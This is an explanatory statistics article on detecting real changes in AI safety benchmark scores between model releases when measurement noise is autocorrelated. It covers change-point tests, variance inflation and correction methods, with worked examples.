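# Detecting real changes in safety benchmark scores between model versions when the noise is autocorrelated

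## Safety scores, model releases and errors that persist

A safety benchmark is a set of test requests used to measure how often an AI language model behaves safely. When a new version of a model is released, people compare its score with the previous version's, and a difference of a point or two can determine whether they consider the new version safer or less safe. Such a difference can also arise without any change in the model's safety, because a finite set of requests gives an imprecise score and the testing setup changes over time. Statisticians use change-point tests to judge whether the mean of a series of measurements shifted at some known or unknown time. The standard versions assume that the error in each measurement is independent of the error in the next, so they report too many changes when errors persist.

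### How a safety score comes about

The requests in a benchmark are called items. A tester sends each item to the model and passes the answer to a grader, which can be a written rule, a person or, in most current work, another language model with instructions for judging. The grader marks each answer safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of items with a safe answer, though some researchers report the unsafe share instead. For example, if a model answers 80 of a benchmark's 1,000 harmful requests unsafely, its unsafe share is 8% and its safety score is 92%.

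Anthropic published a real example in June 2026 in the system card (the test report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its testers used harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, and counted the answers that did not facilitate the harm. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, scored 97.46%, with a stated margin of ±0.13 percentage points. Public benchmarks for attacks on models tend to be small, usually 100 to 500 prompts according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025).

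A safety score depends on the grader's instructions and on how disputed answers are counted. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the judge model returns a single word, safe or harmful. An answer counts as harmful only if it contains help that someone could act on, even if that help is partial or comes with a disclaimer. The researchers checked this judge against 624 answers whose labels they had settled themselves. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, leaves disputed answers out of the unsafe-response rate and counts three empty responses as safe refusals. If 50 of the 1,000 answers in the invented benchmark were disputed, and the 80 unsafe ones were among the other 950, the unsafe share would be 8.4% instead of 8% (own calculation).

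### Chance, the measuring setup and the world outside the test

Suppose the next release answers 10% of the 1,000 requests unsafely. This raises three questions, each of which needs different evidence: whether the score changed by more than chance would explain, whether the change came from the model or the measuring setup, and whether the model behaves differently outside the test.

The score varies by chance because the 1,000 requests are a sample of all those someone might have written, and because a model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats a score as an estimate of the average over an imagined universe of questions, and recommends reporting its standard error, the typical gap between the score and that average. For an unsafe share of 8% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92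 / 1,000), about 0.86 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 6.3% to 9.7% (own calculation). With 150 prompts and a success rate of one half, Beyer and colleagues get an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The square-root formula assumes that the items are unrelated. On popular benchmarks with groups of related questions, Anthropic found that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one this formula gives.

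Two releases usually face the same items, so a paired comparison can match their answers item by item. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study of models altered to run more efficiently, shows that only the items on which two models disagree help determine which is worse. If the new release fails 45 requests that the old one handled safely, and safely handles 25 that the old one failed, the net loss is 20 requests, or two percentage points. The scores differ by 1.6 standard errors when treated as two separate percentages, which chance could easily produce, but by 2.4 in the paired comparison, which chance would seldom produce (own calculation).

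A gap too large to be chance may still come from an instrument change, meaning a change in the items, prompts, grader, test software or serving system that moves the score while the model stays the same. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.98% on harmful requests in its own system card, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. In the June 2026 card, the same model scored 97.46%. Between the two cards, Anthropic had replaced its prompts about violence with a set that focuses more on planning and logistics, and had standardised how it combines results with and without "thinking", the model's written reasoning before an answer. The unsafe share rose by about a quarter, from 2.02% to 2.54% (own calculation), although no change to the model had been announced.

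Some changes are hard to classify. On the consumer site claude.ai, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.51% in the June and July 2026 cards and 99.54% in Anthropic's September card, a rise several times the stated margins. Its score without a system prompt (the standing instructions the site places before every conversation) stayed at 96.94%. Anthropic attributes differences in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates", which it does not itemise, but it also revises the system prompt on a separate schedule. If a new system prompt caused the rise, visitors to the site got safer answers even though the model had not changed.

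Which of two models scores higher can depend on where they are used. In that September card, the newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 94.67% through the API, the interface that programmers use, without a system prompt. The preceding release, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34%. On claude.ai the order reverses, with 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5. These scores don't show how either model handles requests unlike those in the benchmark, and Beyer and colleagues expect the true uncertainty about real use to be much larger than the sampling error. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also finds that older evaluations predict later performance less well, though none of the 12 datasets it covers, from professional and scientific fields, is a safety benchmark in the sense used here. Pooling old results with new ones can even reverse the ranking of two models.

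### Three kinds of series

A snapshot is a version of a model that is meant to stay unchanged while a company serves it, and anyone with access can measure it repeatedly. Most testers stop after a few repeats; for one set of cyberattack tests, Anthropic chose eight runs per model. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) went much further. They gave one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers at 693 points in time. The model should not change during such a series, so there is no date of change to look for, and any movement in the scores is noise or an instrument change.

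A product line gives a different kind of series, with one score per release, where a release is a new version under the same product or family name. An outsider can typically collect only three scores per line. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four lines of openly available chat models through three generations each, with up to nine months between neighbouring generations. The publication dates are public, so an analyst knows exactly when a change could have happened. But with only one score on either side of that date, the analyst can't estimate from the series how much the score would have varied without a new release.

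A service can also be scored continuously. A provider or customer grades a sample of live answers every hour or day, or sends the same requests on a schedule, and within a year has hundreds or thousands of points. The date of any change is then usually unknown, since a provider can alter a service without telling its users. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports sparser data of this sort, from giving GPT models identical prediction tasks over 18 months. In November 2024 the typical error of one model shifted by nearly half a unit within a day, and the researchers later traced the jump to an undocumented change in the API. An analyst who does not know the date has to test every candidate date, and each additional test makes the analyst more likely to mistake noise for a change.

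### Errors that persist

Autocorrelation is correlation between the errors of measurements taken at different times. It is positive when a high error tends to follow a high error. The simplest model of it is AR(1) noise, in which each error is a fixed fraction ρ (rho) of the previous error plus a fresh random part:

e(t) = ρ · e(t−1) + u(t)

With ρ = 0, the errors are independent. With ρ = 0.5, half of each error carries over into the next measurement, a quarter into the one after that, and so on. The table applies the same fresh errors to a model whose true unsafe share stays at 8% (invented figures, own calculation).

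| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh error, in points | +1.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Unsafe share if ρ = 0 | 9.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe share if ρ = 0.5 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

In the bottom row, the first three scores are above 8% and the last two are below it. Someone told that an update went out after the third measurement would see an improvement of 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 points in the row without persistence, even though the model is the same throughout.

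Persistence is easy to confuse with session error, which is an error shared by every item in the same run or period. A session error need not last beyond its session, and adding more items does not reduce it. If each run carried a session error of typically one point, a score of 8% would have a total error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 items and still just over one point with 10,000 (own calculation). The series is autocorrelated when session errors also resemble those of the sessions before them.

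The model itself is unlikely to be the source of persistent errors. A frozen model's weights don't change between separate queries, and unless the surrounding service supplies earlier conversations, every query starts from the same state. Tschisgale and Wulff state what researchers usually infer from this, that repeated queries are independent draws from one unchanging distribution of answers. The inference requires everything around the model to stay constant too, and there are at least four places where it may not.

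The serving system is one source of persistent error. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software framework and even the batch of requests processed together, because rounding errors accumulate differently. A particular mix of machines may stay in use for days. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that when demand peaks, a provider may also shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed copy of the model. This is only a possible explanation for the daily and weekly rhythms they found, since outsiders cannot see how OpenAI handles its load.

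The grader is another source of persistent error. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judge models on more than five million answers and found that the gap between their verdicts varied by model, reaching 24% in the worst case. A grader that scores answers wrongly because of one model's style will do so in every run. Replacing the grader introduces a new error, which lasts until the next replacement.

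Errors from test software also persist, because a tester chooses the settings once and keeps them for months. For one attack on one small Llama model, Beyer and colleagues obtained success rates between 71% and 85% from equally defensible choices of message format, text filter and numerical precision. Corrections to the software can then change a score suddenly. According to the changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a capability benchmark, from 74.72% to 74.01% because improved software caught nine more illegitimate solutions among the same answers.

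The last source of persistent error is reused items. If the 1,000 requests happen to be harder than most, every score based on them is too pessimistic. This mostly helps comparisons over time, because a constant error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The dangerous errors are those that last for several measurements and are then replaced by others, because they look the same as a real change in the scores.

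Neighbouring scores can also be similar because successive releases often share training data and methods, and therefore faults. When Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below its predecessors in July 2026, Anthropic traced the gap mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating, and said it had seen the same pattern in past releases. Two months later, answers about drugs accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall, and answers about disordered eating for a smaller part. An analyst who models that recurrence as autocorrelated noise mistakes a real trait of the models for error. Assuming that the recurrence is inherited is no safer, because Fan and colleagues stress that generations of one model line can differ in training data, tuning and size all at once. Three scores are too few to distinguish inherited faults from persistent error.

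### False detections and missed changes

A false detection is a reported change where none occurred. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. Analysts usually set the rate of false detections at 5%, a figure with no deeper meaning, as Kübler and colleagues note. If nothing has changed and errors are independent, a developer who tests 16 policy areas separately at that rate has a 56% chance of at least one false detection (own calculation).

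A developer who acts on a false alarm delays a release and searches the training process for a fault that does not exist. A false improvement does less immediate harm but is arguably worse later, since the company then advertises a safety gain that its users never receive. A regulator who acts on a false detection holds up a harmless product, and companies will take the next warning less seriously.

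Low power leads to the opposite error, in which a model that has become more dangerous passes for unchanged. In the invented benchmark, a comparison of two separate percentages would detect a real rise in the unsafe share from 8% to 10% only about one time in three. The paired comparison, with the disagreements described above, would detect it about two times in three. If the regulator demanded stronger evidence by lowering the permitted rate of false detections from 5% to 1%, the power of the paired comparison would fall from 67% to 43% (own calculation).

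## Theory: why autocorrelation produces false detections

Persistent errors cause false detections because they make averages less precise than the standard change-point test supposes.

### Testing for a change at a known date

Suppose a company scores its chatbot every week for 40 weeks on the invented benchmark of 1,000 requests, and updates the model after week 20. The unsafe share averages 8.0% before the update and 8.6% after it. To judge that gap, a statistician needs a model of how the scores arise. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Change-Point Detection and Data Segmentation*, start with the simplest one, a signal plus noise:

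X(i) = f(i) + ε(i)

Here X(i) is the score in week i, f(i) is the true unsafe share in that week, and ε(i) (epsilon) is the error. The errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² (sigma squared). If nothing changed, f(i) is the same in all 40 weeks. If there was one change after week τ (tau), f(i) has one value through week τ and another afterward.

The CUSUM statistic measures the gap between the two averages, where n is the number of measurements:

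C(τ) = √(τ(n − τ)/n) × |average up to τ − average after τ|

The square root corrects for unequal numbers of scores before and after the candidate date. If τ is 1, the gap is between a single noisy score and the average of the other 39, so a gap of 0.6 points is weak evidence of a change. Multiplying by the square root gives the gap the same variance, σ², at every candidate date. With 20 scores on each side, the square root is 3.16, so the company's gap of 0.6 points gives a CUSUM statistic of 1.90 points (own calculation).

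The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the 40 scores are under the best single mean with how probable they are under the best pair of means. With normal errors, the test statistic, LR(τ), is the sum of the scores' squared distances from their overall average minus the sum of their squared distances from the two separate averages, all divided by σ². Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that LR(τ) equals C(τ)²/σ², so this test is equivalent to one based on |C(τ)|.

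If item sampling is the only source of noise, σ is 0.86 points and the company's LR is 4.9 (own calculation). The test reports a change because this LR is above 3.84, the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. Without a real change, LR at a date chosen in advance exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. Any gap above 0.53 points would have led the test to report a change.

### Searching for an unknown date

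An outsider who does not know about the update has to calculate LR for each of the 39 possible dates and take the largest value. Each extra date adds a chance of error, so that maximum needs a higher threshold. However, the 39 values are far from independent. Moving the candidate date by a week only shifts one score from one side to the other, so neighbouring dates give similar values. A simple bound that ignores this overlap gives a threshold of 2 log n, or 13.8 for 1,000 measurements. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that this is much higher than necessary.

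Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, simulated more accurate thresholds for long series. For a change in a single quantity such as the mean, the 5% threshold is 3.79 at one fixed date (a simulated approximation to 3.84), 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of dates, and 9.71 for the middle 90%. The company's 4.9 is fair evidence of a change at a date named in advance, but unremarkable as the largest value in a search. The gap would have to be 0.80 points to pass 8.68. If there were no real change, an analyst who searched the middle 70% of a long series with the 3.84 threshold would still report one more than 40% of the time (own calculation).

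Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, describe the mathematics behind such thresholds. If we subtract the overall average from every score and add up the remainders week by week, the running total starts and ends at zero. In a long series with independent errors and no change, the total behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path tied to zero at both ends, and we can calculate how far such a path usually strays from zero. In the company's series, the first 20 scores average 0.3 points below the overall average of 8.3%, so the total falls to −6 points by week 20 and then climbs back. Independent noise would typically take it only 2.7 points from zero by then (own calculation). Persistent errors also carry the total far from zero, because several errors on the same side add up.

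Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found in simulations that when a test searches for a change and there is none, false detections cluster near the beginning and end of the series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving the first and last 15% of dates out of the search, since estimates from a few measurements can be misleading. The test then has little power to detect a recent change, which is the kind a monitoring team most wants to catch.

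The thresholds can also be too low for short series. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and got a maximum of 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72. But when Hansen simulated series from the fitted model, about 10.6% of them produced a maximum at least that large.

Even when a test correctly detects a change, it tends to overestimate the change's size. In one simulation, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz placed a change of half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 measurements. The test found it about half the time, and the estimated change was on average 62% too large. With 400 measurements, the overestimate fell to 7.4%. The bias arises because noise that happens to enlarge a change also makes it easier to detect, and choosing the date with the largest apparent change adds to it.

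### The variance of an average

All of these thresholds depend on how precise an average is. With independent errors, the average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. With correlated errors, the variance also includes the covariance of every pair of errors. If ρ(h) is the correlation between errors h measurements apart, then

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − h/m) ρ(h)]

where the sum runs from h = 1 to m − 1. The term (1 − h/m) is there because a series contains fewer pairs that are far apart than pairs that are close together.

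Four measurements with AR(1) noise and ρ = 0.5 form 16 ordered pairs, counting each measurement paired with itself. The correlation is 1 for each of the four self-pairs, 0.5 for each of the six neighbouring pairs, 0.25 for each of the four pairs two steps apart, and 0.125 for each of the two pairs three steps apart. These correlations sum to 8.25, compared with 4 for independent errors, so autocorrelation roughly doubles the variance of the average (own calculation).

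In a long series, the term (1 − h/m) is close to 1 for all the correlations that matter. Under AR(1) noise those correlations are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, which add up to ρ/(1 − ρ). The factor in brackets becomes

1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The variance inflation factor, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), is 1.86 at ρ = 0.3, 3 at ρ = 0.5 and 9 at ρ = 0.8. Multiplying it by σ² gives the long-run variance. At ρ = 0.8, the standard error is therefore three times what it would be with independent noise, which is about the size of the largest corrections that Anthropic found necessary for groups of related questions.

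Autocorrelation inflates the variance of the mean less in short series than in long ones. *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (Benhamou, 2018) derives an exact formula for the inflation factor. At ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.6 for ten measurements and 2.96 for a hundred. At ρ = 0.8, it is 5.4 for ten and 8.6 for a hundred, compared with a limit of 9 for long series (own calculations from the formula).

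The same result can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average. For a long series with AR(1) noise, it is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). If the 693 points that Tschisgale and Wulff collected had errors with ρ = 0.5, they would be equivalent to 231 independent points (own calculation). People who run random simulations use an inverse measure, the "autocorrelation time". According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a value of 20 means that about 20 successive draws carry as much information as one independent draw.

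Effective sample size is easy to over-interpret. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, stress that it has no single value for a given series, because it depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. For example, persistence that makes an average less precise can make the difference between two neighbouring scores more precise.

### From inflated variance to false detections

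The standard test divides the CUSUM statistic by σ. Under AR(1) noise with long stretches on both sides of the date, the statistic's real standard deviation is σ times the square root of the inflation factor, or 1.73σ at ρ = 0.5. The statistic then passes the 1.96 threshold when it is only 1.96/1.73 = 1.13 of its real standard deviations from zero. A normal variable is at least that far from zero 26% of the time, so the nominal 5% test has a false-detection rate of 26%.

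The table gives the rate for other values of ρ and for shorter stretches. It assumes a known date, normal AR(1) noise that continues across that date, the same number of measurements before and after it, and the correct value of σ (own calculation).

| Measurements on each side | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 15% | 15% |
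| 10 | 13% | 21% | 32% |
| 20 | 14% | 23% | 43% |
| Very many | 15% | 26% | 51% |

Collecting more measurements raises the false detection rate towards the limit in the bottom row, rather than bringing it back to 5%. A longer series makes the averages more precise, but the test's allowance for noise shrinks even faster at first, and then stays too small by a constant factor. In a teaching toolkit on serial correlation, Kirchner gives a comparable figure of roughly 30% at ρ = 0.5 for a 5% test of a regression slope.

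If nothing had changed, a gap of 0.6 points or more would appear in the company's 40 weeks of scores 3% of the time with independent errors, but 18% of the time with ρ = 0.5 (own calculation). An outsider who searched for the date of a change would get false detections more often. In a long series with ρ = 0.5, searching the middle 70% of dates using 8.68, the correct threshold for independent errors, would produce a false detection about 60% of the time (own calculation).

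### When the noise estimate is also too small

These figures assume the analyst knows σ. But analysts usually estimate it from the same series, and persistence can distort that estimate too.

A common way to estimate σ² uses successive differences, meaning each score minus the one before it. This is useful because a real change in the mean affects only one of these differences, whereas it inflates the spread of the scores as a whole. With independent errors, the differences have variance 2σ², so halving their variance gives σ². Positive autocorrelation makes neighbouring scores more alike, which reduces the variance of the differences to 2(1 − ρ)σ², as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out. The method then underestimates σ², although the test needs a larger allowance for noise when errors are positively autocorrelated.

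The two errors multiply, so the variance of the CUSUM statistic is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)² times what the test assumes, or 6 times at ρ = 0.5. For a known date and long stretches, the rate of false detections rises from 15% to 23% at ρ = 0.3, from 26% to 42% at ρ = 0.5, and from 51% to 77% at ρ = 0.8 (own calculation).

The ordinary sample variance also underestimates the true variance, but less severely. Ten successive scores have much of their error in common, so they lie closer to their own average than to the true unsafe share. By Benhamou's formula, the sample variance of ten scores is on average 82% of the true variance at ρ = 0.5 and about half of it at ρ = 0.8 (own calculation). Unlike the bias from successive differences, this bias disappears as the series grows.

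A real change in scores also creates apparent autocorrelation, which makes it difficult to measure ρ first and then adjust the test. If the errors are independent but the mean rises permanently by two standard deviations halfway through a long series, scores in the first half are mostly below the overall average and scores in the second half mostly above it. Neighbouring scores therefore resemble each other, and the estimated correlation between them is about 0.5 (own calculation). *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warns of the opposite mistake, taking positive autocorrelation for shifts in the mean.

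Grantham and colleagues describe extra change points and stronger autocorrelation as competing explanations of the same data. In the global temperature record, for example, a model without autocorrelation suggests surges in warming after the well-known change of trend around 1974. Once the model includes AR(1) noise with ρ of about 0.53, the later surge is no longer statistically significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. Persistent noise could therefore explain the pattern equally well, though warming may still have accelerated.

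### One measurement per release

In the top row of the table, which has one score before the release and one after it, autocorrelation makes false detections less common. At ρ = 0.5, the 5% test gives a false detection only 0.6% of the time, because errors that persist from one score to the next partly cancel in the difference. A constant error cancels completely.

The variance of the difference between two scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A test that treats the errors as independent uses 2σ², which includes the shared error that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the test misses too many real changes. At ρ = 0.5, it would detect a real change of 2.5σ only 39% of the time. A test that used the right variance would detect it 71% of the time while keeping false detections at 5% (own calculation). When each side is an average of several measurements, persistence also inflates the variance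 of the averages. With two measurements on each side, this inflation nearly balances the reduction from the shared error, and with five or more the inflation is larger.

Paired comparisons work on the same principle. In the earlier example of two releases tested on the same 1,000 requests, reusing the requests gave the errors in the two scores a correlation of about 0.58 (own calculation). A paired comparison takes advantage of this correlation, unlike a comparison of the separate percentages.

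Errors cancel only if they last from one release to the next. In a monitoring series with strong persistence (a weekly ρ of 0.9), the correlation between errors nine months apart is less than 0.02 (own calculation), so the errors are practically independent and do not cancel. Reusing the same test items can preserve a shared error for that long, but if the grader is replaced in between, its error does not cancel.

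The order of testing also matters. *Contrasts under Long-Range Correlations* (Kunsch, Beran and Hampel, 1993) studies errors whose correlation fades very slowly. Such errors drastically affect estimates of an absolute level. But in comparisons between conditions, tests that assume independence keep approximately the right rate of false detections as long as the experimenter mixes the conditions at random over time, although they can lose much of their power. Scores ordered by release date are not mixed in this way, because every score of the old release comes before every score of the new one.

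### Session errors and the number of items

The excess caution also arises only if the tester knows the full σ, including the part that varies from session to session. A tester with one run per release usually uses the standard error from item sampling instead, which leaves out session errors.

In this example, two releases both have a true unsafe share of 10%. The tester scores each once, in separate sessions. Each session adds an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, so there is no autocorrelation between sessions. The table compares the threshold from item noise alone with the difference that actually arises. It assumes normal errors and treats the two scores as separate percentages (own calculation).

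| Items | Gap needed for a 5% test, in points | Typical gap without a real change, in points | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 85% |

The threshold shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the session errors alone produce a typical gap of 1.4 points whatever the benchmark's size. With 100 items this hardly matters, because item noise is larger. With 10,000 items the tester will more often than not report a change between two equally safe releases. Even session errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points give a false-detection rate of 17% at 10,000 items (own calculation).

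A small session error can have a large effect because it correlates the errors of all items in the same run. In this example the correlation between any two items is only about 0.001, too small to notice by looking at individual answers. Unlike AR(1) correlation, it does not fade with distance between items, so the inflation factor for m items is about 1 + (m − 1) × 0.001 and keeps growing with the benchmark. With the unrounded correlation, the factor is 2.1 for 1,000 items and 12 for 10,000, which gives effective sample sizes of 474 and 826. The effective sample size of a single session cannot exceed 900, however many items it includes (own calculation).

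A paired comparison does not solve this problem, because it removes only the noise from the items. Suppose the two equally safe releases disagree on 7% of the 1,000 items, as in the earlier example. The paired test then reports a change at a gap of only 1.6 points, compared with 2.6 for separate percentages. Pairing does not reduce the session errors, so this lower threshold raises the rate of false detections from 18% to about 32% (own calculation).

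## Theory: how a change-point test can be corrected

The simplest way to correct the standard test is to raise its threshold in proportion to the extra noise. But the analyst has to estimate that noise from the same scores that may contain a change, and a change in the mean can look like persistent noise. Most of the more elaborate methods are designed to avoid this problem.

### Raising the threshold

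If the analyst knew ρ, they could correct for AR(1) noise by multiplying the LR threshold by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the threshold rises from 3.84 to 11.5 for a date fixed in advance, and from 8.68 to 26 for a search over the middle 70% of dates. The company's LR of 4.9 is below both corrected thresholds, so it is no evidence of a change (own calculation). In simulations by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, multiplying the threshold by the true factor kept false detections at or below the intended rate. The test became slightly too cautious when ρ was close to 1, because the factor overstates the noise in averages of short stretches.

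In practice ρ is unknown, and a short series gives a poor estimate of it. The standard error of the estimate is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 40 scores and a true ρ of 0.5, a typical 95% interval would run from 0.23 to 0.77, so the inflation factor could range from 1.6 to 7.6. With 693 points, as in Tschisgale and Wulff's series, the inflation factor would range from only 2.5 to 3.6 (own calculation).

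An analyst who doubts that the noise is AR(1) can estimate the long-run variance directly, by adding up the covariances between scores one, two, three or more measurements apart. The best-known formula is that of the economists Newey and West:

long-run variance = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − h/(L + 1)) γ(h)

Here γ(h) is the covariance between errors h measurements apart, γ(0) is the ordinary variance, and the sum runs from h = 1 to a cut-off L that the analyst chooses. The weights shrink as h grows, which prevents the estimate from becoming negative, as it can with some other weights.

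The same weights make the estimate too small when errors are positively autocorrelated. At ρ = 0.5 and L = 4, the formula gives 2.2σ² even if every covariance in it is exactly right, while the true value is 3σ². With L = 10 it gives 2.6σ² (own calculation). A larger L reduces this shortfall, but each extra covariance adds estimation error. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2022) reports that weighted sums of this kind tend to be too low, and that changes in the mean make the estimation even harder.

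These estimates are easiest to use when the release date is known. The analyst regresses the scores on a variable that is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The variable's coefficient is the average score after the release minus the average before it, and applying the Newey–West formula to the residuals gives the coefficient's standard error.

In the company's 40 weeks, the ordinary standard error of the 0.6-point gap is 0.27 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. At ρ = 0.5, using the full long-run variance raises the standard error to 0.47 points, which makes the gap 1.3 standard errors. With L = 4 and correct covariances, the Newey–West standard error is 0.41 points. In a long series, that choice of L would cut the false-detection rate from 26% to 9% at ρ = 0.5, and from 51% to 21% at ρ = 0.8 (own calculation). A routine Newey–West correction is therefore much better than none, but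 it does not guarantee a 5% false-detection rate.

### When a change looks like persistence

In the earlier example, a step of two standard deviations halfway through a long series of independent errors produced a lag-one autocorrelation (the correlation between neighbouring scores) of about 0.5. The step adds as much variance as the noise, and neighbouring scores have nearly all of the added variance in common, so they have about half of the total in common. If the company's unsafe share rose by such a step, 1.7 points, after week 20, the autocorrelation over the 40 weeks would be about 0.46 (own calculation).

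An analyst who treats this as AR(1) noise will estimate a long-run variance more than five times too large. The correct LR for this change is about 40, far above the 8.68 that a search requires, but the naive correction reduces it to about 7.5, so the analyst misses the change. Newey–West weights do not help if the analyst measures deviations from the overall average. In a long series, their estimate is (2 + L)σ², which is six times the true value at L = 4 and grows with each added lag (own calculation).

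Correlations between scores further apart can help distinguish a step change from autocorrelated noise. With AR(1) noise and ρ = 0.5, the correlation between scores ten measurements apart is 0.001. With a step halfway through 400 scores, the correlation is about 0.46 (own calculation). However, correlations in some types of noise also fade this slowly, so a high correlation at this distance does not prove a change.

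A better approach is to subtract the average of each side of the candidate change point separately, then estimate the autocorrelation from the residuals. This removes the step, so it no longer counts as noise. In the worked case, the estimated autocorrelation falls to about zero and LR returns to around 40.

Subtracting a separate average from each side of the split also removes some genuine persistence, so the estimate of ρ is too low. With 20 scores on each side and a true ρ of 0.5, the estimate averages about 0.4, which gives an inflation factor of 2.3 instead of the correct 3 (own calculation). Searching for the change date makes this worse, because the analyst splits the series where the averages differ most, and that split absorbs part of the noise even when there is no change. One remedy is to simulate many series without a change, apply the whole procedure to each, including the search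 and the estimate of ρ, and set the threshold from the results.

Gallagher, Lund and colleagues (2021), in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints*, examined the ratio of annual rainfall in New Bedford to that in Boston, a series with three apparent shifts. Ignoring the shifts gave an estimated autocorrelation of 0.547, and subtracting a separate average for each period gave 0.273. The corresponding inflation factors are 3.4 and 1.8 (own calculation).

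If part of the series is free of changes, an analyst can estimate ρ from that part. Fang and Siegmund (2021), in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals*, simulated 150 measurements with ρ = 0.6 and a change of slope at the 50th. Estimating ρ from the whole series gave 0.76 and a test statistic of 2.74, just below the threshold of 2.83. Estimating it from only measurements 65 to 150 gave 0.61 and a statistic of 4.31. Their theory does not justify this method, although they report that it worked reasonably well in many simulations. For safety scores, repeated runs of one snapshot could provide the data without changes, as long as the grader and serving system behave the same way during the comparison.

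### Modelling the autocorrelation

Other methods remove the autocorrelation before testing for changes. Subtracting ρ times the previous score from each score turns AR(1) noise into independent errors, so the analyst can then apply a standard test.

This also turns a real step change into a spike followed by a smaller step. At ρ = 0.5, a shift of 2σ appears at full size in the first score after the change, but at half that size in every later one. The noise shrinks less, to 0.87σ (own calculation).

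In *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean of an AR(1)*, Chakar, Lebarbier and colleagues (2014) estimate ρ with a method that is robust to shifts in the mean. They divide the median absolute difference between scores two steps apart by the median for neighbouring scores, square the ratio and subtract 1. This works because under AR(1) noise the variances of these differences are 2σ²(1 − ρ²) and 2σ²(1 − ρ), whose ratio is 1 + ρ. A shift affects only one or two differences of each kind, so it hardly moves either median.

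Their program, AR1seg, subtracts the estimated persistence, finds the best set of dates for each possible number of changes, and chooses the number with a criterion that penalises extra changes. It assumes that ρ and the noise variance are constant. The spike after each shift can produce a spurious second change one measurement away, so the program then deletes segments that contain a single score. A later paper, *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean of an AR(p)* (2015), extends the method to AR(p) noise, in which each error depends on the previous p errors.

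Gallagher and colleagues also start from differences between neighbouring scores, but they use the autocorrelation of those differences. For AR(1) noise, the estimate of ρ is 1 plus twice that autocorrelation. They then predict each score from the ones before it and run a standard test on the prediction errors. In the worked case, where the noise is independent, their formula gives about 0.07 instead of 0.46, because the step affects just one of the 39 differences. A shift of five standard deviations would raise the estimate to about 0.26 (own calculation), but a shift that large stands out among the differences, so the analyst can remove it before estimating ρ.

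The method requires many more scores than changes, and noise that follows the same AR(p) pattern throughout. On the rainfall record, it estimated the autocorrelation at 0.255, close to the estimate with separate averages, while AR1seg's formula gave −0.268. An analyst who used AR1seg's figure would lower the threshold, which should be raised according to the other estimates.

Both methods assume that the true mean stays constant between changes. DeCAFS, a program by Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, also allows it to drift. In their model, each score is a true mean plus AR(1) noise, and the mean takes a small random step at every measurement as well as occasional abrupt ones. The program looks for the history of the mean with the lowest total cost:

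cost = Σ (drift step)²/d² + Σ (fresh error)²/s² + β × (number of abrupt shifts)

Here d and s are the typical sizes of a drift step and a fresh error, and β is the penalty for an abrupt shift. A movement in the mean counts as abrupt only if its penalty as drift would be greater than β. With the common choice β = 2 log n, a movement in a 40-score series would have to exceed 2.7 times a typical drift step to count as abrupt (own calculation).

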